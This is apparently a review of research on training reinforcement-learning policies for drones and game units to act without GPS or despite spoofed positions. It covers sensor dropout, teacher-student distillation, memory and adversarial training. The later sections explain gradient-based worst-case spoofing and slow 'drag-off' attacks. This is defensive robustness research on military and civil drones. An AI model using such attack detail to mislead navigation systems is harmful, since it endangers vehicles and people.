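A better retrained policy would change how the loss in Withdrawing Attack splits between unfamiliar inputs and missing information. With a retrained win rate of 0.98, the unfamiliar-input loss would be 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28, and the information loss would be 0.93 − 0.98 = −0.05. A negative value that large would mean that the policy trained with GPS was not very good either. The battle would then look much like the other two, where the fall in win rate comes from unfamiliar inputs and training can remove it.

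### The researchers' conclusions

The researchers present the retrained win rate as an upper bound on what a policy can achieve without GPS. Because the two scores in Withdrawing Attack are equal, they conclude that their method performs as well without retraining. The scores do match, but they would support the claim that retraining is unnecessary only if 0.70 were close to the best possible score, and results from other work on the same map suggest that it isn't.

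A true upper bound would be the score of the best possible policy without GPS. That policy can never beat the best possible policy with GPS, since a policy that has the coordinates can ignore them. A trained policy is only what one training run found, so its score is a lower bound on what is achievable. The score of 0.94 in Air-Ground Recon shows that a policy can win at least about that often without GPS, but a policy that beats the 0.70 in Withdrawing Attack may also exist.

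In the other two battles, the unadapted policies fell well short of the retrained ones, by 0.26 and 0.15. By the study's figures, then, retraining was unnecessary in one of the three battles. The abstract describes the policies as resilient to denied GPS, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in lost games in Air-Ground Recon.

The researchers also conclude that their method can limit the damage in all three battles even if only one unit has GPS. Their results support this in only two of the battles. Compared with total denial, partial denial raised the win rate by 0.13 in Withdrawing Attack and by 0.12 in TigerClaw, but left it unchanged in Air-Ground Recon.

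Even where partial denial was better, the reason is unclear. Units that keep GPS may help the others through their messages, or they may just fight better because their own inputs are normal. In Withdrawing Attack, one unit in three kept GPS and the team regained more than half of the lost win rate. This might mean that units helped each other, although a team's win rate need not rise in proportion to the number of units that work properly. A test with the messages switched off would have helped separate the two explanations.

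The study also includes no policy retrained for partial denial, in which some of a team's vehicles are jammed and others are not. It therefore shows how much an unadapted policy's performance drops under partial denial, but not how much of that drop training could remove.

### What the experiment leaves out

The policies kept perfect relative coordinates for every unit in view. On a real drone, these coordinates would contain sensor errors, and jamming would also corrupt any that the drone calculated from radioed positions. Jamming in the field could therefore remove much more information than the experiment did.

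The radio links also worked throughout the GPS test, which matters most in Air-Ground Recon. The win rate there was 0.97 with three rounds of messages per step but only 0.33 with one, a larger drop than the complete loss of GPS caused. When Yu and colleagues switched off all messages in their version without GPS, the win rate fell by about 20 percentage points in one variant of Withdrawing Attack. Messages mattered less on their other maps, which they attribute to mostly stationary enemies whose starting positions the units already knew. The 2024 study did not test what happens when units trained with GPS lose both GPS and messages, though a jammer at the front could well cause that.

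GPS in the experiment either works or reads zero. The experiment does not model a position that gets gradually worse, a receiver that loses and regains the signal, or a state estimator that continues by dead reckoning. Feeding the policy zeros probably causes a larger loss from unfamiliar input than a short outage would on a vehicle with a good estimator. The results also do not apply to spoofing.

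Policies can cope with the loss of position more easily when battles are predictable. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the unit's number. These policies did as well as normal ones on several of the standard maps and failed completely on only four, which do not include the Withdrawing Attack map. They could succeed because units start in the same places every time, which lets a policy memorise a sequence of moves. When *SMACv2* randomised the starting positions and unit types, policies of this kind failed on every map.

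A policy that can partly rely on memorised moves needs to know its position less than a drone over unfamiliar ground does. The high scores without coordinates on the Withdrawing Attack map therefore show that a policy can do without its position in that game, but they are weak evidence about kiting in general and even weaker evidence about real combat. Air-Ground Recon is a better test in this respect because its ground units start in random places, and losing GPS did the most damage there.

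The researchers tested changed starting positions separately from GPS loss. Their method's win rate in Withdrawing Attack fell from 1.0 to between 0.54 and 0.78, depending on the change. Two of the three changes lowered the win rate at least as much as losing GPS did. A deployed system would often face jamming in a new situation, but the study has no results for the two together.

The enemy follows fixed rules in all three battles, so it never takes advantage of units that have lost their way. A human opponent who controlled the jamming could choose when to start it, for example just as the ground units set off.

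Finally, the researchers tested only one method with GPS denied. They report no win rates under that condition for plain QMIX or the three other methods that learn to communicate, which they compared it with. We therefore cannot tell whether the learned messages and the shared picture made the policies more robust to jamming, or whether a much simpler policy's win rate would have fallen just as little.

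## Training policies to act without a position signal

The retrained policies in the StarCraft experiment never had GPS in training or in battle. A real vehicle usually has satellite navigation at launch and loses it along the way, so its software must work with and without the signal and handle the change between them. Engineers can prepare for this in three ways.

Developers can train a second policy without a position signal and have the vehicle switch to it when the signal fails. This leaves the original policy unchanged, but the vehicle needs a reliable way to detect the failure.

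Developers can also continue training the original policy without the position signal. This should take less training than starting again, because skills such as avoiding masts still apply. However, *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) found that further training quickly makes a policy worse in situations it does not encounter early in that training. A drone trained further only on jammed flights may therefore navigate worse when its satellite position is available.

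The third way is to hide the position at random during training, so that one policy serves both cases. If the position is missing on a fraction *p* of training flights, training maximises

*J*(mixed) = (1 − *p*) · *J*(with signal) + *p* · *J*(without signal)

A policy that receives a flag for whether the position is valid can in principle learn to act without the position and still perform as well when it is available. In practice, the two cases share a network of limited size and a limited amount of training, so improving performance in one may reduce it in the other.

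### Sensor Dropout

In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), Liu, Siravuru and colleagues called the third approach Sensor Dropout and tried it on a simulated racing car. The car had three groups of inputs: a laser scan, images from a front camera, and ten numbers about its motion, including a simulated GPS signal.

With *M* groups there are 2^*M* − 1 combinations that leave at least one group switched on, which makes seven for the car. During training the algorithm repeatedly picks one of these at random and sets the features from all other groups to zero. It then multiplies the remaining features by

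*α* = (number of features in all groups) / (number of features in the groups still on)

so that the next layer of the network receives about the same total input as before. The pattern of groups that are on and off also goes into the network. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for choosing different actions under different combinations, to reduce jerks when a sensor fails.

A policy trained in the ordinary way drove badly once it lost some of its sensors, especially the camera. The Sensor Dropout policy could still drive with both the camera and the laser blocked. With every sensor working, its final score was slightly lower than the ordinary policy's.

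The experiment provides little evidence about jamming in particular. The car's position input was its position relative to the centre line of the track, which can also be worked out from the laser scan, and no test removed GPS alone. The tests also assumed that the car had already detected which sensors had failed.

### DropPath

In the same year, Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues (2017), in *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a wheeled robot to drive up to a drinks can in a small arena. The robot carried one laser scanner and received readings from two more in the corners of the arena over an unreliable wireless link. They wanted a network that still worked when the link failed, so they hid each remote scanner's readings half of the time, a technique called DropPath.

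Hiding the scanners during ordinary training gave poor results, so they split the training in two. First they trained a network with all three scanners until it stopped improving. Like the StarCraft networks, it estimates a value for each action, written *Q*(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in situation *s*. They then continued training with scanners missing, but no longer on the reward. The new objective was to reproduce the first network's values:

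loss = [ *Q*(*s*, *a*; all scanners, first network) − *Q*(*s*, *a*; some scanners missing, new network) ]²

Without the second stage, the network did worse than random actions when it lost the remote scanners. With it, the network did about as well as one trained on the robot's own scanner alone, and its performance with all three scanners working barely dropped. In the terms used for the StarCraft results, the second stage removed roughly all of the unfamiliar-input loss, leaving only information loss. For example, a robot with only its front scanner often could not find a can behind it.

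Bohez and colleagues do not explain why hiding the scanners from the start failed. One likely reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning computes its training targets from the network's own estimates of the next step, so missing inputs lead to poor estimates and bad targets. In the second stage, by contrast, the targets are fixed and use all the scanners. However, Liu and colleagues hid sensors throughout training without this problem.

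### How often to hide the input

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a fusion reactor with different proportions of the sensors hidden. They then tested them in simulation with 33 of the 114 magnetic sensors switched off, the same 33 that were broken on the real machine. The average error in the plasma's shape was 5.4 cm for a policy trained with 10% of the sensors hidden and 4.1 cm for one trained with 30% hidden. At 50% the average fell slightly further, to 3.9 cm, but the policy lost control of the plasma's configuration for some target shapes. A policy trained only on those 33 failures reached 3.4 cm, so preparing for every possible pattern of failure added 0.7 cm to the 30% policy's error.

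The best rate there was close to the real rate of failure, but this is not true everywhere. *SLA* (2026), a study of robot arms, hid the robot's readings of its own state in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of training samples. Success averaged 38.1%, 79.2%, 53.9%, 61.9% and 56.7%, respectively. Hiding some of the readings raised success considerably, apparently because it stopped the policy from replaying memorised movements without using visual input. Differences between training runs may partly explain why success did not rise or fall steadily with the rate.

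Hiding inputs during training can also make a policy much worse. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested a two-armed robot on six tasks. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with all its inputs, and in 2 of 30 when the cameras dropped out at random for 10% of its decisions. A policy trained with randomly chosen inputs hidden succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with all its inputs. The researchers trained a third policy by hiding whichever input the network was relying on most, adding a term that discouraged reliance on one input, and gradually raising the rate of hiding from zero to 60% and returning it to zero. That policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials both with and without the camera dropouts. With only five trials per task and condition, small differences mean little, but the fall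 from 14 to 2 is large.

### Teachers that see the true state

Engineers can also use the simulator's exact state. They first train a *teacher* by reinforcement learning with the true position and speed as inputs, then train a *student* that receives only onboard sensor readings. The simulator records the situations the student reaches while flying, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each. Training adjusts the student to match those actions. The student has to do at least some of the flying, because otherwise it would practise only on the teacher's nearly perfect flights and never learn to recover from its own mistakes. *ARMOR* (2025) applies a similar scheme to falsified sensor readings.

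The method has a weakness that comes from its mathematics. If training minimises the squared difference between the two actions, the student's best answer is the teacher's average action over all the states that fit what the student has observed:

*a*(student) = E[ *a*(teacher) | observations so far ]

Suppose two drones are on opposite sides of the goal but have identical observations. The teacher turns one right and the other left. The student learns the average of the two turns, so it flies straight ahead and misses the goal in both cases.

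A teacher that always has its exact position has no reason to fly past a landmark to check where it is, so the student never sees that manoeuvre. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) describe this as a known failure of the method. In their experiments with simulated walking bodies, copying a teacher became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the motors. A drone in gusty wind has a similar problem, because its movements no longer follow its commands closely. Adding some noise to the teacher's training could improve the student.

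### Why memory helps

A policy can calculate its speed from two successive positions. Calculating position from speed requires dead reckoning, which means adding up all the drone's movements since its last good position. A network without memory cannot do this, because it receives only the latest speed. A recurrent network carries numbers forward from each step to the next and can use them to keep a running total of the movements. *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) found that simulated robots were much harder to control when the policy received only speeds than when it received only positions, even with memory. A jammed drone is better off if it had a good position before the outage, but its position estimate still drifts.

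Training with exact positions can help a policy that will later have to act without them. In *Informed POMDP* (2023), simulated robots acted on joint speeds alone. Training that also used the true joint positions gave better final policies in 13 of 18 tasks.

Memory can greatly improve navigation. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a simulated drone had to avoid other aircraft. A policy without memory levelled off at about 10% success with three other aircraft. A recurrent policy passed the 75% success rate needed to advance at every stage, up to ten aircraft. The researchers could also read the drone's position out of the recurrent network's memory, which shows that the position was stored there but not that the network had worked it out by dead reckoning.

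### A quadrotor that flies without a state estimator

*End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza, 2026) combined a teacher with a recurrent student. The quadrotor receives a photograph and must fly to where it was taken. The policy's only inputs are the current camera image, the photograph and its own previous command. It gets no position, speed or gyroscope readings, but a low-level controller still carries out its thrust and rotation commands.

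Training has four stages:

1. A teacher learns to fly from 12 numbers: the position and orientation of the goal relative to the drone, and the drone's speed and rotation.
2. A recurrent network learns to estimate those 12 numbers from the images and past commands. It also learns to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of them, a list of 128 numbers.
3. The student combines this network with a copy of the part of the teacher that chooses actions, and learns to imitate the teacher. At first the teacher flies half of the steps, and its share then falls to zero.
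4. Reinforcement learning improves the student's own flying.

On 1,000 simulated flights in buildings it had not trained in, the student succeeded 64.8% of the time after the third stage and 82.3% after the fourth. Part of that gain probably came from learning to avoid walls, because the researchers switched off collisions during the third stage. Reinforcement learning from scratch never got past the easiest level. Without memory, the second-stage network's error was nearly 12 times as large, and its error in estimating rotation was almost 24 times as large.

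The researchers then flew a real quadrotor indoors without training the policy further, and it succeeded on 21 of 25 flights. With so few flights, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 94%.

This shows that a small drone can reach a nearby goal without satellite navigation or any other separate position estimate, but not that it could cross a large field to a set of coordinates. In the simulated tests, the goal was at most ten metres away and its photograph had to overlap with the drone's first view, so the camera could measure the offset to the goal. In the real flights, a workstation ran the policy and sent the commands by radio, a link that a jammer could also attack.

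A student policy trained by a teacher with extra information can still depend on position. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) used maps of the quickest route in training but not in flight. Their drone succeeded on 86% of simulated flights and flew 20 times outdoors without a collision. However, the policy receives the drone's speed, the direction of the goal and a number based on the distance to the goal, so the drone still needs a source of position. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed their policy for flight without satellite navigation and supply the position from cameras and inertial sensors.

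### A test of total loss, blackout and flicker

*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) compares four policies under several kinds of sensor failure. A simulated robot crosses a 14 by 14 metre arena with 20 obstacles, using two cameras, a laser scanner, touch sensors and the direction to its goal. The experiment removes cameras rather than satellite navigation.

All four policies learned by copying a route planner, and all have memory. FLYNN-LiDAR is a network wired like a fruit fly's brain, and SmallWorld is a comparison network with artificial wiring. The other two use the standard image networks MobileNet and EfficientNet. Only these two had camera images and laser readings hidden at random during training.

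| Policy | Trained with dropout | All sensors | Cameras off | Laser off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYNN-LiDAR | No | 96.6% | 64.6% | 83.8% |
| SmallWorld | No | 88.8% | 53.0% | 71.4% |
| MobileNet | Yes | 86.6% | 56.6% | 83.8% |
| EfficientNet | Yes | 85.2% | 44.6% | 84.2% |

Losing the laser lowered the scores of the two policies trained with dropout by only 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 17 points for the two trained without it, as dropout should. Losing the cameras lowered the scores of all four by 30 to 41 points, and the policies trained with dropout had no clear advantage. The best policy overall was trained without dropout.

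These results cannot isolate the effect of dropout, because the policies also differ in network and training time, and each was trained only once. A fair test would train the same network with and without dropout.

In the blackout test, the cameras failed during runs of at most 12 seconds. FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded on 65.2% of runs when the cameras failed at the start, 72.4% when they failed after two seconds and 87.6% after six. Later failures left less of the route to cover without cameras. MobileNet did slightly worse when the cameras failed after two seconds (52.8%) than at the start (58.0%), but with 250 runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

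Flicker did much less harm. With the cameras off for half of every four-second cycle, FLYNN-LiDAR still succeeded 89.6% of the time, and the best of the other three reached 73.6%. Information from two seconds earlier is still useful, and the laser provides data while the cameras are off.

The robot always received the direction to its goal, which is the input that jamming would corrupt on a real vehicle. With the cameras and laser both off, the four policies still reached the goal on 36% to 45% of runs, which suggests how much knowing the direction helped.

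### One policy, or two and a switch

Liu and colleagues compared their single policy with a system in which a learned switch chose among three policies, each using one group of sensors. When they added noise to the sensors, the switched system's score fell by 51.7% and the single policy's by 9.8%. This is only weak evidence against keeping a backup policy for jamming, because none of the three policies could combine sensors and the test added noise without removing any sensor.

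Engineers canntrain a separate policy for every combination of failures among 114 sensors. If satellite navigation is the only concern, they can train two policies, one that uses the signal and a backup that works without it. They can test each one separately, and adding the backup cannot make the original worse.

The weak point of using a separate backup policy is the switch to it. The system can usually detect jamming, but it often can't detect spoofing. An intermittent signal could also make the vehicle alternate between two policies that behave differently. If the backup policy has memory, it needs either to run in parallel from the start of the flight or to receive the last good position at the switch. Otherwise its memory is empty when it takes over, and it has no position from which to start dead reckoning.

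A single policy can also contain a switch that makes it ignore a faulty sensor. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a four-legged robot that uses a depth camera to see the ground ahead. The policy estimates the shape of the terrain and how uncertain that estimate is, and a gate shuts out the camera when its input looks unreliable. The gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8, which prevents rapid switching. In simulation with badly corrupted images, the robot crossed ordinary terrain in 95% to 100% of trials, compared with 73% to 96% without the gate and the uncertainty estimate.

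In a third version, the teacher had never trained with its view of the terrain hidden, so its student had no useful example to copy for walking without vision, and the robot failed every trial. A switch therefore helps only if training has produced a good behavior to switch to. The robot could also fall back on its joint and motion sensors to walk, but a drone over an empty field has no comparable substitute for a position signal.

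### What the training costs

These studies required modest computing time. Wang and colleagues trained teacher and student in about 4.5 hours on one consumer graphics card. The second stage of DropPath added a million training batches to the original 1.5 million. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) found that hiding inputs slowed early training but led to similar or slightly better final scores.

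The loss in normal performance varies more. It was slight for Sensor Dropout and negligible for DropPath, but the random version tested by Shikada and colleagues eliminated most of the policy's successes. Including enough training examples with all sensors working seems to help. In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued training an existing robot policy with all cameras working in 60% of the examples. With every camera available, the policy solved 54% of its tasks, compared with 53% for a copy trained equally long with nothing hidden.

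The same study shows the limit of such training. When all cameras failed 30% of the way through pick-and-place tasks, the original policy completed none of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and the improved policy completed about 5%. The other sensors did not provide the missing information.

The hardest drawback to measure is poor performance in kinds of signal failure that training did not include. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that most earlier work ignored outages that last over time. Suppose training hides a drone's position independently at each step with a probability of one half. At ten steps per second, the chance of going a full second without a position is (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and a one-minute outage would practically never occur. A recurrent policy could do well in this training by remembering the position for a few tenths of a second, then fail the first time it meets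 real jamming. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by making most of their simulated failures last until the end of the task.

The value that replaces the missing position during training also matters. Training with zeros does not expose a policy to a dead-reckoned position that drifts for ten minutes and then jumps when the signal returns. To prepare the policy for that, the simulator would have to reproduce the vehicle's own state estimator, including its drift, validity flags and sudden corrections.

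## Training policies against false positions

The policies in the previous section learned to act without a position. Spoofing is harder to train for because the false coordinates look normal. A policy trained only for missing positions will steer by these false coordinates.

Training can make a policy less sensitive to its position input, so that a moderately wrong position hardly changes the action. However, a policy that treats two positions 60 metres apart alike cannot respond to a real difference of 60 metres. Training can also teach a policy with memory to compare the position with its other readings over time and to discount it when they disagree. This comparison fails when the false position drifts more slowly than the other sensors do.

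### A model of false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out a formal model of the problem. Their example is a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are slightly wrong. The car's true state *s* follows normal physics throughout. An adversary changes only the observation, from *s* to *ν*(*s*), and the policy *π* acts on the false version:

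action ~ *π*( · | *ν*(*s*) ), next state ~ *p*( · | *s*, action ), with *ν*(*s*) in *B*(*s*)

The set *B*(*s*) contains the false observations the adversary may use, such as all positions within 60 metres of the true one. Without such a limit, the adversary could make the observations useless, and training would not help.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) models an adversary that picks the most harmful observation for the policy to receive. In ordinary partial observability, by contrast, each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. The paper also warns that "robust reinforcement learning" often refers to a different problem, in which the policy sees the true state but the world behaves differently from the simulator, for instance because the vehicle is heavier.

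Zhang and colleagues prove that one can calculate how badly a given policy does against the strongest adversary, but finding the best policy is harder. In their three-state example, the adversary swaps the observations so that the normally optimal policy always chooses the wrong action and gets no reward. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because the swap doesn't affect it. They also prove that among policies without memory there may be none that is best in every state.

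Adding attacked observations to the training data made training unstable or helped little against strong attacks in most of the environments tested. Penalizing policies for choosing different actions when given the true observation and a false one close to it worked better.

### Keeping drones apart with false positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to simulated delivery drones. The drones cruise at 20 m/s along two fixed routes, each about 10 km long, which cross at one point and merge at another. Once a second, the policy commands each drone to slow down or speed up by 2.57 m/s, or to hold its speed. Two drones within 100 metres of each other count as a near mid-air collision.

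Each drone gets its position from GPS and broadcasts it. A drone's observation is a table with one row for itself and one for each of up to five neighbours within 500 metres. Each row lists a drone's position, heading, speed, distance to the destination and previous action. Every row depends on GPS, so spoofing can corrupt the whole table.

At each step the policy receives the true table with probability 1 − *R* and the worst table within fixed limits with probability *R*. The limits include 60 metres in each horizontal coordinate, 2 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in heading. If the reported positions of two drones shift in opposite directions, the apparent gap between them changes by up to 120 metres along each horizontal axis, which is more than the 100-metre safety distance.

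The reward depends on the true positions, which the simulator provides. A penalty begins when a neighbour comes within 500 metres and grows as the gap closes, with a further penalty of 1 inside 100 metres. There is also a small penalty for changing speed.

### A formula for the worst table

Searching for the worst table at every training step would be slow, so the researchers derived a formula. It uses the value *V*(*S*), the total future reward that the policy can expect from situation *S*, which a second network learns to estimate. A small change *δ* to the table changes the value by roughly the slope times the change, added up over all the entries:

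*V*(*S* + *δ*) ≈ *V*(*S*) + Σ *gᵢδᵢ*, where *gᵢ* = ∂*V*/∂*Sᵢ*

Each *δᵢ* can lie anywhere between −*κᵢ* and +*κᵢ*, where *κᵢ* is the limit for that entry. Since each *δᵢ* appears in only one term, the adversary can minimise the terms separately. It pushes every entry to its limit in the direction that lowers the value:

*δᵢ* = −*κᵢ* · sign(*gᵢ*)

The formula produces the whole table of false positions from one gradient calculation. For example, if the value rises by 0.001 for every metre a neighbour moves east, the formula places that neighbour 60 metres too far west, which lowers the value by 0.06.

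The formula is exact where the value network is linear over the whole permitted range. Elsewhere, its error is at most (*L*/2) · Σ*κᵢ*², where *L* measures how quickly the slope changes. The formula is therefore most reliable for small shifts, and 60 metres may not be small in a task with a 100-metre safety distance.

The formula also searches for the table that would be worst *if it were true*, which may not be the table that leads to the worst action. Value falls as drones get closer, so the formula will often make neighbours look closer than they are, and the policy will react to a nonexistent danger. That can still cause trouble, for instance when a drone slows down in front of another. But an attacker who wanted a collision would more likely make a close neighbour look far away. The adversary in the model by Zhang and colleagues minimises the reward that follows from the policy's actual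 response, so it could choose that attack.

### Two training phases and two penalties

In the first phase, Zongo and colleagues train an ordinary policy and its value network on true tables, then freeze both. In the second phase, they train a new policy on false tables, at values of *R* from 0 to 0.5. The formula always uses the frozen value network, so changes in the new policy do not alter the attack.

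The second phase adds two penalties. Both use the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical:

invariance penalty = *D*( *π*( · | true table) ‖ *π*( · | false table) )

anchoring penalty = *D*( *π*(ordinary)( · | true table) ‖ *π*( · | true table) )

The invariance penalty discourages the new policy from acting differently on true and false tables. The anchoring penalty keeps it close to the ordinary policy when the table is true.

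The researchers ran 100 simulated episodes. With true tables, the two policies were about equally safe. The ordinary policy had almost no near mid-air collisions up to an *R* of about 0.25, and the robust policy had almost none up to about 0.35. At *R* = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 per episode and the robust policy had about 5.

At the highest rate of false tables, robust training thus prevented roughly 13 of the 18 near mid-air collisions they caused. Some of the remaining 5 may be due to missing information, but better training might prevent others, since the policy never trained with *R* above 0.5. The gain is modest at lower rates because the ordinary policy already coped with one false table in four, probably since a drone can correct a wrong speed change a second later.

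Both penalties were necessary. With the invariance penalty alone, the policy had many near mid-air collisions even when every table was true. A policy can satisfy that penalty by ignoring the table and always doing the same thing, which may be roughly what happened. With the anchoring penalty alone, the policy did well when *R* was low but much worse when it was above about 0.5.

### How much the mathematical bound guarantees

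Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected loss of value:

loss ≤ *γR* / (1 − *γ*) · *Q*max · √(2*B*)

Here *B* is an upper limit on the average invariance penalty, *Q*max is the largest possible size of the total future reward, and *γ* is the discount factor for later rewards. The reasoning is that if the policy acts almost the same on true and false tables, one false table reduces the total future reward by at most *Q*max · √(2*B*). A false table arrives with probability *R* at each future step, and the discount weights of those steps add up to *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

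The experiment used *γ* = 0.99. At *R* = 0.35, the first factor is 0.99 × 0.35 / 0.01 = 34.65, so

loss ≤ 34.65 · *Q*max · √(2*B*)

Every reward in this task is zero or negative, so all values lie between −*Q*max and 0, and the loss can never exceed *Q*max anyway. The bound adds information only if 34.65 · √(2*B*) is below 1, which requires

*B* < 1 / (2 × 34.65²) ≈ 0.0004

This condition is very strict. Suppose a policy that receives a certain true table slows down half the time and holds its speed the other half. For *B* to stay below 0.0004, the policy would have to slow down at least 48.6% of the time when it receives the false version. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of *Q*max, *B* would have to be about 0.000004, which allows the policy's rate of slowing down to change by only 0.14 percentage points.

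The researchers do not report the value of *B* that their policy reached, so the bound cannot be used to calculate how safe the policy is. The bound also applies to lost reward, not the number of collisions. An earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues is similarly loose. At *γ* = 0.99, it is informative only if no permitted false observation changes the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point. Both bounds are more useful as reasons to add the invariance penalty than as guarantees.

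### Attacks that move the position slowly

Zongo and colleagues say the main limitation of their model is that it draws errors independently at each step. A real spoofer can carry out a *drag-off* attack. It first sends a signal that matches the genuine one, so the receiver locks on without a jump. It then moves the reported position away from the true one, slowly enough that the implied motion stays plausible. At half a metre per second, the error reaches 60 metres in two minutes.

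Independent errors, like independently hidden positions, almost never last that long. They are also easier to spot, because a drone with a top speed of 36 m/s cannot move 60 metres in a second. A policy with memory, or a filter in front of the policy, could reject many of them. The researchers expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

Experiments with simulated robots support that concern. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limited both the size of the error and its change from one step to the next:

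|*pₜ*| ≤ *ε* and |*pₜ*₊₁ − *pₜ*| ≤ *ε*/5

where *pₜ* is the error at step *t*. A walking robot trained to withstand independent errors kept its balance against those, but tended to fall to one side when the errors kept pointing the same way. The researchers then trained policies against a growing collection of attackers that obeyed the second limit. Under such attacks, these policies scored 45% higher on average than the best earlier method.

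In practice, the second limit can make a learned attacker stronger, because a strong attack can be easier to find among fewer choices, even though an attacker without the limit could use all the same errors. A policy's measured robustness therefore depends on how good the test attacker is. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, found attacks that cut performance by 34% to 54% in policies with one of the best defences of the time.

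In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the safety cost that simulated robots incurred by leaving a permitted area or breaking a speed limit. They trained one policy against an attacker that chose each step's error separately. When a new attacker linked its errors over time, the average cost rose from 8.6 to 25.3 in one task and from 4.6 to 29.3 in another, but hardly changed in the other two. The linked attacker also tried to reduce the reward, so the linking may not explain the whole increase.

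### Detecting a false position from past readings

*ARMOR* uses memory and teacher-student training to help a simulated quadcopter cope with persistent errors. The teacher network receives the drone's position, speed, attitude and rotation rates, along with facts that only the simulator can supply: which sensor is under attack, the corrupted values, the size of the error and the duration of the attack. It condenses these inputs into a short internal summary, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to fly from it.

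The student network must produce the same summary as the teacher without information about the attack. It reads the last 200 steps of sensor data, in which a false position may gradually become inconsistent with the measured speed. Training also rewards it for identifying the type of attack and for leading the policy to the same actions as the teacher would. The policy stays unchanged when the student replaces the teacher.

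The GPS attacks add an error of 1 to 20 metres for up to 60 seconds. A flight succeeds if the drone ends within 5 metres of its goal. The comparison includes a policy trained against a learned adversary (RARL) and a system that combines a learned policy with a conventional stabilising controller (HRP):

| Method | GPS attack: success | GPS attack: crashes | Slow GPS attack: success | Slow GPS attack: crashes |
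|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ARMOR* | 87% | 0% | 80.7% | 0% |
| RARL | 82% | 0% | 63.2% | 18.4% |
| HRP | 40% | 50% | 58.5% | 22.0% |

The slow attacks, in which the error grows steadily or in small steps, increased *ARMOR*'s average deviation from about 0.1 to 3.2 metres, although it still did better than the other two. Against the ordinary GPS attacks its lead over RARL was only five percentage points. An ordinary policy that received the sensor readings directly crashed on every flight in the GPS test.

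Another test attacked sensors that had not been attacked in training. A version trained only on gyroscope attacks succeeded on 70% of flights under GPS attack and crashed on 5%, while RARL with the same training succeeded on 5% and crashed on 70%. A version trained only on GPS attacks succeeded on 60% of flights when the gyroscope was attacked, and on 50% when the accelerometer was attacked as well.

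These results may not carry over to a real drone, because the student can recognise a false position only if its other readings are more accurate than that position. The paper describes no natural drift in the sensors not under attack. VectorNav estimates that an industrial-grade inertial sensor drifts about 40 metres in a minute, which is twice the largest GPS error in these tests. A drone that relied on such a sensor alone could not tell a slow attack from the sensor's own drift.

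Another limitation is the student's 200-step memory, which covers four seconds if the simulator runs at 50 steps per second. Once an attack has lasted more than 200 steps, every position in that memory is false. The student may still notice that the position is drifting, but it can no longer compare it with a position from before the attack. If the error then stays constant, the readings look normal.

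### A policy tested on attacks it had not trained on

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tests whether training on artificial errors prepares a policy for spoofing. A simulated drone flies to a goal past moving obstacles. It observes its offsets to the goal and to the obstacles, along with the obstacles' velocities. A false position shifts both offsets.

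They start with a policy that has already learned to fly while an adversary interferes with its actions. They then train it on false observations in stages, making the errors stronger each time. Like the formula by Zongo and colleagues, their method uses gradients to choose harmful errors, but it takes ten small steps instead of one large one. At every stage the training also examines the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the predicted value and the value that the next step implies:

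error = *r* + *γQ*(next step) − *Q*(this step)

The training sorts these errors by size and compares them with the sorted errors from the previous stage. It adjusts the value network to keep the two sets similar, so that the network retains what it learned earlier. The whole adaptation took 2.35 hours on one workstation.

The first spoofing test shifted the drone's reported position by a constant offset for the whole flight. The adapted policy reached its goal on 99% to 100% of flights. The best of the other robust methods succeeded on 20% to 24%, and some failed on almost every flight. The plain policy, which had no robust training, did better than these other methods but considerably worse than the adapted policy. So training a policy against one kind of false observation can make it perform worse against another kind.

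Success here means reaching the goal within 500 steps. It does not mean flying without collisions, so the 99% is not a safety figure.

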